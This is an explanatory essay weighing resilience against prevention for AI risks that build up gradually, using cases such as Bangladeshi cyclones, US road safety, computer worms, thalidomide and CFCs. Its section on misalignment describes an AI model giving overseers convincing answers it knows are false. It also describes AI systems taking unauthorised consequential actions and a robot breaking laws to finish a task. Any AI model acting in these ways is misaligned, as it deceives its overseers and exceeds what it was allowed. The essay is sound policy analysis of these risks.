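# Resilience or prevention: how to manage AI risks that build up gradually

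## The choice between resilience and prevention

Managing risk from artificial intelligence (AI) means keeping AI systems from causing serious harm and limiting the harm that they cause anyway. Much of the public discussion concerns a sudden leap, in which one system becomes far more capable than anything before it. Gradual AI risk is the risk of severe harm that builds up over years of AI development and use, without such a leap. For example, fraud and cyberattacks may get a little cheaper to carry out every year, or banks, hospitals and ministries may hand over one decision after another to AI systems until their staff can no longer do the work themselves.

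An official or a company that expects AI risk to grow gradually has to decide whether to put money and people into resilience or prevention at the source. Resilience is the capacity of a society or system to limit harm, withstand it and recover from it. People build most of this capacity before the harm occurs, although the word is associated with recovery. Prevention at the source means acting on the AI system or its developer to stop anyone from building, training or releasing a dangerous system.

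Prevention has received most of the attention so far. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) describes existing governance efforts as heavily concentrated on it, through alignment research, testing, usage limits, audits and regulation. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, finds the same imbalance in writing on loss-of-control incidents, in which an AI system takes consequential actions that its developer or operator did not authorise. Very little of that writing covers what to do once such an incident has begun. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes resilience the final pillar of risk management, arguing that the most advanced AI will cause some incidents even with safeguards in place. The focus on prevention may still be right if effort does the most good there.

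Supporters of the resilience view compare AI to electricity or the internet. They think it is very important but will change society slowly and can be controlled by ordinary means. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the main protection against AI's dangers comes from adaptation and from defences outside the AI model. They say policymakers should strengthen those defences, gather evidence and stay ready to change course.

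On the prevention view, the critical case is misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the intent of its developer or user without being told to. Such a system has to be stopped at the source because it may evade, weaken or outrun later defences. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, argues that when a harm could significantly damage humanity, nobody can wait to observe it in the world before deciding how to mitigate it.

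### Timing and place

The disagreement involves two separate questions: when someone takes a measure (before or after harm) and where the measure acts (on the source of the danger, or downstream, where the harm would land). People easily mistake it for a disagreement about timing alone. Road safety has familiar examples of every combination of timing and place.

| | At the source: the car and its maker | Downstream: the road and the people on it |
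|---|---|---|
| Before harm | The maker tests the brakes before selling the car | Passengers fasten their seat belts |
| After harm | The maker recalls the model after its brakes fail | An ambulance crew treats the injured |

A developer can test an AI model before release, or withdraw and retrain it after an incident. A company worried about AI-written fraud can filter its email beforehand and restore its files from a backup after an attack. The email filter is a downstream defence, a safeguard outside the AI model, placed where harm would occur. Software patches and DNA order screening are other examples.

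Seat belts and brake tests both come before the crash, so the principle of acting before harm is no reason to prefer one to the other. An argument for controlling AI at the source needs another reason. Unlike a carmaker, a developer can't recall an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because the copies are already on other people's machines. For such models, almost nothing can be done at the source after harm occurs, so more depends on the other three boxes in the table.

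Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, divide the path to harm into five steps. A developer creates a capability, the capability spreads to users, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. Measures on the first two steps modify the capability or its spread. They call measures on the later steps adaptation, which takes the available capabilities as given and tries to reduce the damage. One of their examples is spear phishing, in which an attacker sends personalised fraudulent emails to get into a company's systems. The company can make its staff's contact details hard to find (avoidance), train staff and restrict access to sensitive files (defence), or plant misleading documents so that stolen material is less useful (remedy). Adaptation can be proactive or reactive, so a decision to act on the later steps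 still leaves open when to act.

They draw a parallel with climate policy, where mitigation means cutting emissions and adaptation means preparing for the warming that happens anyway. They cite an estimate by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation. Building sea walls doesn't make emission cuts pointless, and the parallel makes relying on only one approach look odd for AI too, though it doesn't show how to divide effort between them. Few people do take such a position. Shah and colleagues include hardening society's defences in their plan against misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that they are not against aligning models.

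### Anticipation and resilience

The preference for resilience is older than the debate on AI. In *Anticipation versus resilience*, a chapter of *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky contrasted two strategies. Anticipation is control by a central mind, which tries to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage, for example by banning certain medical drugs. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers once they have appeared, and to learn from them. An example is a biomedical industry that can invent new drugs for new diseases.

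Aaron Wildavsky preferred resilience because of uncertainty. Wildavsky and Wildavsky write in *Risk and Safety* that to anticipate well, people must know what kind of harm to expect, how probable it is, and which remedy works without making matters worse. They seldom know all of that. Resilience requires less foresight and more general resources, such as wealth, knowledge, energy, communication and organisational capacity, which are useful whichever danger turns up. Guarding against the wrong danger leaves less money for dealing with the dangers that do occur.

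Wildavsky did accept anticipation when people can predict a change well and also know well what to do about it, according to *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, the sociologist James Short's (1990) review of the book. If a dam has a known crack and engineers know how to mend it, for example, they should mend it. Where only one of these conditions holds, Wildavsky still leaned towards resilience, since a confident prediction with no good remedy can lead to a costly and useless ban. He was more open to anticipation in *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), an earlier letter written after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. There he described the choice as a balance, proposed guarding against only "the most likely or most dangerous" evils, and granted that leaving everything to resilience would overload the capacity to respond.

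The 1988 exception depends only on how much is known about the harm, not on how bad it would be or whether anyone could recover from it, though the 1979 letter gives severity some weight. This matters a good deal for AI because the feared harm is both poorly understood and possibly permanent. The knowledge test favors resilience for such a harm, but a test based on permanence would favor prevention.

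Short also doubted Wildavsky's argument that, since society grows safer while new hazards keep arriving, the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short replied that many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists have only just discovered, often through public health monitoring set up by active governments, and that Wildavsky's preferred policies might not have produced that monitoring. He also stressed that backups protect a system only if they fail independently of the parts they back up, a condition Wildavsky stated only in passing. When a single fault defeats several safeguards at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure, adding safeguards protects less than it seems to.

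That condition matters for how people now apply Wildavsky's ideas to AI. He argued that a whole system stays adaptable only if its parts face risks. *Searching for (AI) Safety* (2024), a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, uses this rule to argue for open-source AI as a cornerstone of safety. The argument works if the parts fail separately and others learn from their failures. It is weaker if thousands of companies build on one model and inherit the same flaw, which can happen with both open and closed models.

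### Four approaches to a new technology

In *Resilience*, the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens (2017) describe resilience as one of four ways to govern an emerging technology. Two of the others, risk analysis and precaution, are meant to act before harm occurs. Risk analysis uses scientific data to estimate a danger and reduces it to an acceptable level, which suits a new chemical that laboratories can test. Precaution restricts a technology until someone has shown that it is safe enough. Their example for precaution is research that makes the H5N1 flu virus more contagious, because an escape could be catastrophic and irreversible.

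The other two approaches, liability and resilience, come after harm. Liability makes whoever caused an injury pay for it, as after a crash involving a self-driving car. Resilience, in its simplest form, is "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". It has two dimensions, which for an electricity network hit by a storm are how few households lose power and how quickly the company reconnects them. Marchant and Stevens class resilience as an after-the-fact approach because its measures take effect only once something has gone wrong, but they note that planning can come earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor adopt the definition but describe resilience as a mixture of action before and after harm.

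Marchant and Stevens chose AI as their example of a technology to manage mainly through resilience, although they also wrote that the case for precaution is much stronger when the likely risks are serious and irreversible. They justified the choice by arguing that the danger of a superintelligent system was too "diffuse and distant" to justify giving up AI's benefits. That judgement was about AI in 2017 and is now dated. The Singapore Consensus describes work on the cyberthreats that followed Mythos, a 2026 model from the developer Anthropic, as crucial in "the coming months". Cyberattacks are a different danger from superintelligence, but severe AI risk as a whole is no longer distant. Someone who accepts the framework of Marchant and Stevens could now reach a different conclusion.

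Borrowing their term raises a further problem, because they sort approaches by timing and by whether each one permits or prohibits a technology, not by where they act. Their list of resilience measures includes stockpiles and redundant systems, which sit downstream, but also product recalls and "kill switches", which act on the technology itself. Even if AI calls for resilience, it takes a separate argument to show that the main defences belong downstream.

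### Misuse, accident and misalignment

The right measure against a danger depends partly on whether anyone intends the harm. Misuse is when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, such as a hacker who has a model help attack a power station. In an accident, the system gets something wrong and nobody intends harm. Shah and colleagues call these cases mistakes. In their example, an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line and burns it out because it has no information that the line needs maintenance.

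Misalignment differs from both. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot that is told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and that ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. The user isn't malicious and the robot carries out the command, but the command failed to capture what the person wanted. Shah and colleagues instead define misalignment as requiring the system to cause harm knowingly, in a very broad sense of "know", and against the developer's intent. Their standard example is a model that gives its overseers convincing answers while having the information that they are false. Failures like the robot's tend to become obvious quickly, whereas convincing false answers can pass inspection. Most of the worry about misalignment concerns failures of this second kind.

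Some gradual harm fits none of these categories. Shah and colleagues reserve the term "structural risks" for harm that arises from many people, organisations and AI systems acting together, and that correcting any one person or system could not have prevented. A company could contribute to such harm even if every model it sells is aligned. They leave structural risks outside their technical plan because addressing them often requires new norms and institutions.

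"Prevention" also has two meanings. One is nonproliferation, which means limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI, through export controls on chips, licences for developers or a ban on open-weight models. The other is making the system itself safe, whoever holds it, by training it to act as intended and testing whether it does. Google DeepMind's plan treats the two separately. It aims to prevent misuse by blocking bad actors' access to dangerous capabilities, and it addresses misalignment by trying to build an aligned model, then monitoring and restricting that model in case the attempt has failed.

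Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments against prevention are arguments against nonproliferation. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and that training costs keep falling, so enforcement would require unprecedented international coordination and ever harsher measures. They add that concentrating AI in a few companies would leave many applications exposed to the same flaw. If all of this is right, many organisations will have powerful AI, but it does not follow that they can skip making their systems safe. If anything, the need for safety would grow with the number of organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor argue separately for dealing with misalignment downstream, and that argument has to be judged on its own merits.

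The boundary is not always clear. Narayanan and Kapoor count removing dangerous knowledge from a model as a nonproliferation measure, although it alters the system itself. Success at one kind of prevention can also worsen the other problem. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. An AI system that reliably does what people want is also more useful to people who want to do terrible things. They think alignment methods could in principle avoid this side effect, and they suggest good governance, among other measures, to contain misuse.

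### What "gradual" leaves open

"Gradual" can mean smooth or slow, and progress can be smooth without being slow. Shah and colleagues assume there will be no large jumps in general AI capability so long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow fairly steadily. They explicitly set no limit on how fast progress could be in calendar time, because AI may come to automate AI research and so shorten every step. Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformative effects to take decades, however fast AI methods improve, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. Factories were slow to adopt electric power, for example, and its productivity gains did not appear in the statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station.

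Both assumptions could be true, and they would protect against different harms. Slow adoption delays harms that depend on wide adoption, but a criminal group can use a new hacking tool without waiting for the rest of the economy to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves include sudden increases in offensive capability among the shocks that resilience has to deal with, along with the release of an open-weight model or the theft of a closed one.

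Slow growth does provide time. The adaptation buffer is the period between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability, during which people can build defences. A buffer's value depends on the offence-defence balance (whether the capability helps attackers or defenders more in the field concerned) and on whether anyone uses the time. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that regulators were slow to act on social media, where it is very hard to trace a harm to a particular product.

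A slow harm can also be irreversible. Gruetzemacher distinguishes losses of control from which recovery would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. He places gradual disempowerment, in which humans slowly cede influence to AI systems, in the costly group, though this is an assumption of his framework, not a finding. In the process he describes, people depend on AI for so long that they lose essential skills and control over infrastructure, or can no longer agree to switch the systems off. Recovery then gets harder every year, as the people who could have taken the work back retire and nobody trains replacements.

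## Past hazards that were managed through resilience

Supporters of resilience argue largely from history. Societies have learned to live with dangers they could not or would not stop, and supporters expect them to do the same with AI. Cyclones in Bangladesh, road traffic in the United States and computer worms on the early internet are among the best examples, though the evidence is much better for cyclones and roads than for worms. Societies also waited and adapted with social media feeds, and the results have been much worse.

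### Cyclones in Bangladesh

Cyclones in Bangladesh kill mostly through storm surges, in which the storm drives seawater over the land. The coast is flat and crowded and lies at the head of a triangular bay. About 40% of the world's recorded storm surges occur there, according to *Reduced death rates from cyclones in Bangladesh* by Haque, Hashizume and colleagues. The deadliest cyclone on record struck this coast in November 1970. The UN's weather agency, the WMO, puts the toll at 300,000 to 500,000 people in *World’s deadliest tropical cyclone was 50 years ago* (2020).

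Bangladesh's experience with cyclones shows what downstream defences can do by themselves. Nobody can stop a cyclone at its source, so Bangladesh never had to choose between those defences and prevention.

The defences came in stages. Engineers began building coastal embankments in 1960. After storms in 1960 and 1961 killed around 20,000 people, the government built 132 two-storey council offices whose upper floors doubled as shelters (Alam, 2026, *Non-evacuation to cyclone shelters*). Early warnings and the Cyclone Preparedness Programme, a network of village volunteers, followed the 1970 disaster. The programme now has 76,000 volunteers, in units of ten women and ten men. *Building Resilience from the Grassroots* (Haque, Haider and colleagues, 2022) describes how they go through their villages with megaphones and hand-held sirens, then help frail, disabled and pregnant residents reach a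 shelter. Shelter building sometimes stopped in the years between disasters and resumed after each severe storm.

| Year | Deaths in Bangladesh | The storm | Protection at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 300,000 to 500,000 | Large surge over low-lying islands | Some embankments and shelters, no volunteer network |
| 1991 | About 140,000 | Category 4, surge of about 6 metres | Warnings and volunteers, but too few shelters, and flooding made three in five unusable |
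| 2007 | 3,406 | Category 4, landfall in the south-west | About 1,500 shelters and a large evacuation |
| 2020 | 26 | Winds of 150 km/h, after landfall in India | More than 2.4 million people in 14,636 permanent and temporary shelters |

The death tolls are uncertain, but this hardly affects the trend. Haque, Hashizume and colleagues use 500,000 deaths for 1970 and 4,234 for 2007, a fall of more than 100-fold. *WMO Assessment of Weather and Climate Mortality Extremes* puts the 1970 toll at 300,000. With that figure and the official 3,406 for 2007, the fall is still almost 90-fold.

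The bigger difficulty is that the storms were not equally dangerous. The fairest comparison is between 1991 and 2007, because both storms were Category 4. *Why relatively fewer people died?* (Paul, 2009) notes that most observers credit the government's forecasts, warnings and evacuation for the lower toll in 2007, but it adds several reasons that had little to do with policy, including the duration of the surge and the time and place of landfall.

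Seo and Bakkensen (2017), in *Is Tropical Cyclone Surge, Not Intensity, What Kills So Many People*, estimate that every additional 10 centimetres of storm surge in South Asia raises deaths by about 10% to 14%. At that rate, the 2007 surge would have had to be three or four metres lower than the one in 1991 to explain the whole 40-fold fall in deaths between the two storms. That would be a large difference, since the 1991 surge was about six metres high. The calculation is rough and ignores where each storm landed, but it suggests that a lower surge accounts for only part of the improvement.

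Comparing people who went through the same storm avoids most of this problem. In May 1985 a cyclone hit Urir Char, an island with no shelters, and Sandwip, an island with at least eight. The families studied on Urir Char lost 40% of their members, compared with 3.4% on Sandwip, according to *Cyclone Deaths in Bangladesh, May 1985* (1986). The islands may also have differed in other ways, such as their height above the sea. *Risk factors for mortality in the Bangladesh cyclone of 1991* (Bern et al., 1993) surveyed 45 housing clusters with 1,123 people after the 1991 storm. Nearly 22% of the people who didn't reach a brick or concrete building died, while everyone who reached one survived. The sample wasn't random, and the people who reached a solid building may have been fitter or lived closer to it, but only a very strong bias would produce a gap that large.

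Good forecasts achieve little if nobody acts on them. Cyclone Nargis left more than 140,000 people dead or presumed dead in Myanmar in 2008, six months after the Bangladeshi storm that killed 3,406. Forecasters had issued an international warning several days ahead. Haque, Hashizume and colleagues attribute the deaths partly to the warning spreading poorly inside the country and to the government taking too little responsibility.

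The most recent figures are weaker evidence than they look. Bangladesh has had only one Category 4 landfall since 1991, according to Alam. The geographer Tariqul Islam says in Bishop Grosseteste University's *BGU lecturers suggest improved disaster risk reduction policy for Bangladesh* that every severe cyclone since 1991 has come ashore either in the Sundarbans, a mangrove forest that weakens storms, or well west of the border. He expects a landfall on the central or eastern coast to do far more damage. A storm in 1994 seems to be an exception, since it struck the eastern coast with reported winds of up to 250 km/h. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, partly credited the new shelters with saving lives there, but the storm also hit against the tide, which kept the surge down.

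A few quiet decades are weak evidence that a country is resilient to cyclones, because a small number of storms do much of the harm. *The Human Impact of Tropical Cyclones* reports that two events caused more than two-thirds of all cyclone deaths worldwide between 1980 and 2009. The 26 deaths in 2020 show that Bangladesh can now move millions of people out of the way of a moderate storm, but nobody yet knows how well the same system would work in a storm as severe as the 1991 cyclone.

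The defences also protect lives much better than property. The 2020 cyclone destroyed more than 55,000 houses in Bangladesh, according to the final report on the storm in ReliefWeb's *Bangladesh*. Its damage across three countries exceeded $13 billion. The system also still depends on persuading people to leave home. Alam interviewed 362 older heads of household along the coast and describes staying away from the shelters as still a dominant response. Over the years, people have given reasons such as distrust of warnings, fear of theft and worry about their animals.

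### Road traffic in the United States

Governments could have restricted cars far more than they did, but they held back, mainly because cars were so useful. For decades they treated crashes as the fault of drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that in the car's early decades, people did not consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility. The activist Ralph Nader attacked this attitude in his 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed* and criticised the government for safety standards so lax that drivers had to be perfect to avoid an accident. New legislation then created the federal agencies that later became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

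William Haddon, a physician, was their first head. He studied road injury much as an epidemiologist studies a disease, and argued that people are injured when energy reaches the body faster than the body can bear. A safety programme can therefore act at three points. Before the crash, it can keep drunk drivers off the road or improve brakes. During the crash, it can spread the force over a longer time and a larger part of the body, with a seat belt or a steering column that collapses. Afterwards, it can get the injured to hospital quickly. Earlier campaigns had concentrated on the first point, and especially on the driver. Haddon still tried to prevent crashes, but he assumed that many would happen anyway and that engineers could make them survivable without first working out who was to blame.

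By 1968 the government required seat belts in new cars. Laws requiring people to wear them followed, starting with New York's in 1984. Over the decades, cars also gained energy-absorbing steering columns, airbags and eventually electronic stability control, which helps prevent skidding.

In a video for its 50th year, NHTSA said the death rate per mile had fallen to a quarter of its 1970 level. It estimated that at the 1970 rate, nearly 120,000 more people would have died in the previous year. Recent rates are a little above one death per 100 million vehicle miles, so the 1970 rate must have been between four and five.

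Progress has stalled since then. The rate was 1.08 in 2014 (NHTSA, *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*) and 1.10 in 2025 (NHTSA, *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*). Annual deaths exceeded 42,000 in 2022, then fell back to 36,640.

These figures reflect every change that affected road deaths, including better hospitals and less drunk driving. To isolate the effect of vehicle technology, NHTSA (2015) used the number of actual deaths and its estimates of each technology's effectiveness to calculate how many more people would have died without these technologies. It estimated that they saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. Seat belts account for 329,715 of these, more than half, and energy-absorbing steering for another 79,989, according to Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has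 Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*. The total includes improvements that carmakers introduced voluntarily or ahead of the rules, so it measures the effect of technology rather than regulation. It also doesn't show whether people drive less carefully in cars that protect them better.

NHTSA later estimated in *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* that federal vehicle safety standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019. Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), writing for the agency, compared the standards' costs and benefits over the same period. The trade magazine Collision Repair Mag gives the totals as roughly $1 trillion in costs and $17.3 trillion in benefits.

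Writers on AI sometimes count all this as a win for resilience, though the rules on seat belts and airbags act at the source, on the product and its maker, before release. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a blog post, lists seat belts, airbags and crumple zones with speed enforcement and changing attitudes to drink-driving as ways society adapted to the car. The law requires manufacturers to fit seat belts and airbags. A carmaker must certify that a new model meets the federal standards, and it can't legally sell one that doesn't.

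Road safety combines regulation of manufacturers with resilience. Many of the most effective rules require manufacturers to limit injuries in a crash rather than prevent the crash. They also depend on drivers and passengers, since a seat belt protects only people who wear it. Because the rules bind manufacturers, road safety does not support leaving AI developers alone. The closest equivalent for AI would be a law requiring developers to build in features that limit the damage when a system fails, such as a reliable way to shut it down.

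It also matters who is protected. Seat belts and airbags protect the people inside the car, but pedestrian and cyclist deaths have risen. The Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2020) links the increase to the growing number of sport utility vehicles.

### Internet worms and automated bug-finding

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another, often without anyone opening a file or clicking a link. In January 2003, a worm called Slammer infected most of the vulnerable machines on the internet in about ten minutes. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

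In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan put the damage from such worms in the billions of dollars. They write that attackers briefly had a complete advantage, and that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Governments didn't try to stop worms at the source, which would have meant controlling who could write and run software when anyone with a computer could do both.

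The software industry responded to worms by fixing the weaknesses they exploited. Microsoft moved to a monthly schedule for security patches in late 2003, and in 2004 it released an update to Windows XP that turned on the built-in firewall by default. Browsers became harder to attack. Later, many companies began paying bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who report flaws. These measures count as downstream defences because they protected the software under attack rather than restricting the attackers' tools.

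Windows was also a clear case of common-cause failure, since one flaw exposed a large share of the world's computers at once. But because so many computers ran Windows, Microsoft could also protect a vast number of them by changing one default setting.

It is hard to say how well all this worked, because no figure comparable to deaths per mile exists for worms. Worms on the scale of those in the early 2000s became rarer but never disappeared. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm disrupted hospitals across England by exploiting a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months before. As with Slammer, many organisations hadn't installed the patch.

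Kapoor and Narayanan draw a stronger lesson from automated bug-finding. A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of odd or malformed inputs until it breaks. A symbolic execution engine works out mathematically which inputs would lead a program down each possible path, including the dangerous ones. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that these tools have been "superhuman" for years, in the sense that they find flaws on a scale no human can match. Anyone could download them for free, yet defenders gained more than attackers did, partly because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore question why the further improvement that language models bring should require drastic government action, when society absorbed the earlier tools without it.

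Fuzzers are a real precedent, but only for one step of an attack. A fuzzer finds inputs that make a program crash. A skilled person still has to choose which program to test, work out whether the crash is exploitable, write the exploit, pick a victim, break in and decide what to do next. Free fuzzers made none of these other steps much easier, so the small number of people who could carry them out continued to limit the number of serious attacks.

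Worms acted without supervision, but they could only carry out the instructions their authors had written, and they became much less useful once people patched the flaws they relied on. An AI agent that finds a flaw, writes the exploit, selects the targets and changes its approach when blocked would combine abilities that used to be separate. Society has no track record of coping with that combination, and the AI-enabled attacks of 2026 are a more direct test of whether it can.

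The defenders' advantage was also uneven. A large software company can run a fuzzer on its own code every night, but a school or small hospital usually has to wait for its suppliers to issue a patch and then find someone to install it. Kapoor and Narayanan accept much of this. They say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk, and they don't expect the transition to be smooth by default. They conclude that governments should pay to defend such places. That seems right, but it also means that the earlier success won't repeat itself automatically.

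### Social media feeds

The algorithms that decide what people see on social media are a kind of AI. For years, most governments let companies deploy them and waited to see what happened. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the result a failure. They say the companies arguably gave safety too little weight, and competition made matters worse when TikTok's success led rivals to rely more heavily on recommendations. The market did not correct the problem, and regulators were slow to step in.

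Narayanan and Kapoor's main explanation is that harm from a feed is extremely hard to attribute. When a plane or a car fails, investigators can usually connect the injury to the product, and the company's reputation suffers at once. A teenager's depression or a country's political polarisation has many possible causes. Almost everyone of the same age uses similar products, so researchers struggle to find a comparison group. They describe the research as still inconclusive and contested. They also note that transport has had more than a century to develop safety standards.

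The wait-and-adapt approach works only if people find out what is going wrong and respond, and that hasn't happened with feeds. If the harm is serious, governments have failed to act on it. Because the research is inconclusive, it is also possible that feeds do less harm than their critics believe and that regulators were right to hold back. Even then, society has failed for well over a decade to establish that the harm is minor. In Bangladesh, by contrast, a survey after the 1991 storm was enough to show that solid buildings saved lives.

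Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. AI-written fraud is closer to transport because it leaves a victim and a bank record. A ministry that slowly loses skills because it hands its decisions to AI systems is much closer to social media, since no single event marks the damage and it is hard to tell which system caused it. Narayanan and Kapoor propose gathering evidence and requiring transparency before harm becomes obvious. This would help, but it takes more foresight than learning from failures usually does.

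### What the successes cost

Bangladesh had purpose-built shelters before 1970 and a volunteer warning network well before 1991. Cyclones still killed about 11,000 people in 1985 and about 140,000 in 1991, because there were too few shelters and many people distrusted the warnings or feared thieves would rob their homes if they left. Even on the lowest estimates, the major cyclones between 1960 and 1991 killed more than 450,000 people. The defences are still underfunded. In *Tropical cyclones in Bangladesh*, Islam (2025) found substantial funding gaps between 2000 and 2013 and heavy dependence on foreign aid.

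Delay also harmed American drivers. Seat belts have saved more lives than any other vehicle technology on NHTSA's list, yet the first state law requiring people to wear them came 16 years after the federal requirement to fit them. Seat belt use rose from 66% about 30 years before the agency's anniversary video to 91% by the time of the video. More than 36,000 people still die on US roads each year, and the country has in practice accepted these deaths as part of driving.

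The losses from worms were mostly financial and far smaller, but some were probably avoidable. Kapoor and Narayanan think it plausible that government action to improve cybersecurity could have reduced the damage during the worst years.

In each case people knew about a useful defence long before they applied it widely, and they often acted only after a disaster. Bangladesh was able to learn this way, though many people died, because most of the country survived each storm and could build more shelters afterwards. A government that plans to manage AI the same way is assuming that the early failures will be visible enough to learn from and small enough to recover from.

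## Past hazards that had to be controlled at the source

People learned to live with cyclones, road crashes and computer worms by suffering them and then improving their defences. This works badly when the damage is permanent and has already spread widely by the time anyone notices it. Harmful medicines and ozone-depleting chemicals did this kind of damage, and governments dealt with them mainly by regulating the companies that made them.

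### Medicines

In 1957 the West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide, a sedative it advertised as harmless. Many pregnant women took it for nausea. If a woman takes it between about three and five weeks after conception, often before she knows she is pregnant, it can stop her child's limbs from developing. It harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide before it was completely withdrawn in 1962, according to the Society of Toxicology. Many had hands or feet attached close to the trunk, and some had damage to the heart, ears or eyes.

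Doctors could not undo this damage. Each birth revealed harm done about eight months earlier, and in the meantime other women had gone on taking the drug. Doctors in West Germany and Australia made the connection in late 1961, four years after the launch. The connection was easier to spot because missing limbs are otherwise very rare. A drug that made a common birth defect slightly more common could have stayed on sale much longer.

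The United States escaped most of the harm from thalidomide. A 1938 law, passed after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people, required companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe. An application succeeded automatically unless the agency objected within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who handled thalidomide, kept objecting that the evidence was incomplete. She was mainly worried about nerve damage, and had no evidence of birth defects until the news arrived from abroad.

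The drug reached Americans anyway, because the law hardly regulated clinical trials. Its American distributor, Richardson-Merrell, sent more than 2.5 million doses to over 1,200 doctors. *The True Story of Thalidomide in the US* describes this supposed trial as an unauthorised marketing programme. About 20,000 American patients had taken the drug by 1962, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. The usual count of affected American children is 17, including some whose mothers got the drug abroad, though survivors argue the true number is higher.

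In October 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. A company now had to show that its drug was safe and prove with controlled studies that it worked, and it could not sell the drug until the FDA actively approved it. The law also tightened the rules on trials and required researchers to seek patients' consent.

The 1962 law's requirement that drugs be proven effective was an odd answer to thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative. *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the FDA might well have approved the drug eventually. It quotes two drug researchers who thought that even the 1962 law would not have kept thalidomide off the American market, because of the rodents used in animal tests. If they are right, Kelsey's objections mattered mostly because they delayed the drug's approval. Americans learned from injuries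 to children in other countries, which was possible only because a rule at the source had held up sales at home.

Requiring proof that a drug works protects people in a different way, because a drug with no benefit can't justify any risk. From the 1940s, American doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriage. A controlled trial in 1953 found that it didn't work, but doctors kept prescribing it until 1971, when researchers linked it to a rare vaginal cancer in the daughters of women who had taken it. No safety test before sale would have detected a cancer that takes about 20 years to appear, but a requirement to prove effectiveness could have taken the hormone off the market for this use in the 1950s. The FDA later reviewed 3,443 products it had cleared before 1962 and judged 1,051 of them ineffective.

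The 1962 law also had drawbacks. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman counted about 42 new drugs a year in the decade or so before the law and about 16 a year afterwards. He concluded that patients lost more from missing or late medicines than they gained from avoiding useless ones. The comparison probably overstates the law's effect, because introductions had started to fall before 1962 and some of the missing drugs would have been worthless. Even so, people who die waiting for a good drug are much harder to count than children with missing limbs, so regulators have a constant reason to be too cautious.

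Thalidomide is back on sale. The FDA approved it for a complication of leprosy in 1998 and later for a blood cancer, on condition that patients who could become pregnant use contraception and take regular pregnancy tests. These precautions are downstream defences, and they work because the regulator knows who makes the drug and can stop pharmacies from dispensing it unless the precautions are followed.

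### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic chemicals that companies once put in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and solvents. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that they could destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet light. Because almost nothing breaks CFCs down near the ground, they drift upwards until strong ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine. The chlorine then attacks ozone in a cycle:

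Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so it can react again. A single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a harmless compound.

CFC molecules take years to reach the upper atmosphere, and the main ones last for roughly 50 to 100 years. If a government had waited until people were harmed and then stopped all emissions overnight, the gas already in the air would still have caused decades of further damage. This is the main reason learning from failure was a poor strategy for CFCs.

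The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured a loss of ozone caused by them. In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, while researchers still disagreed about the cause of this "ozone hole". Research flights over Antarctica that August and September produced the strongest evidence that CFCs were the cause, too late to influence the treaty's text.

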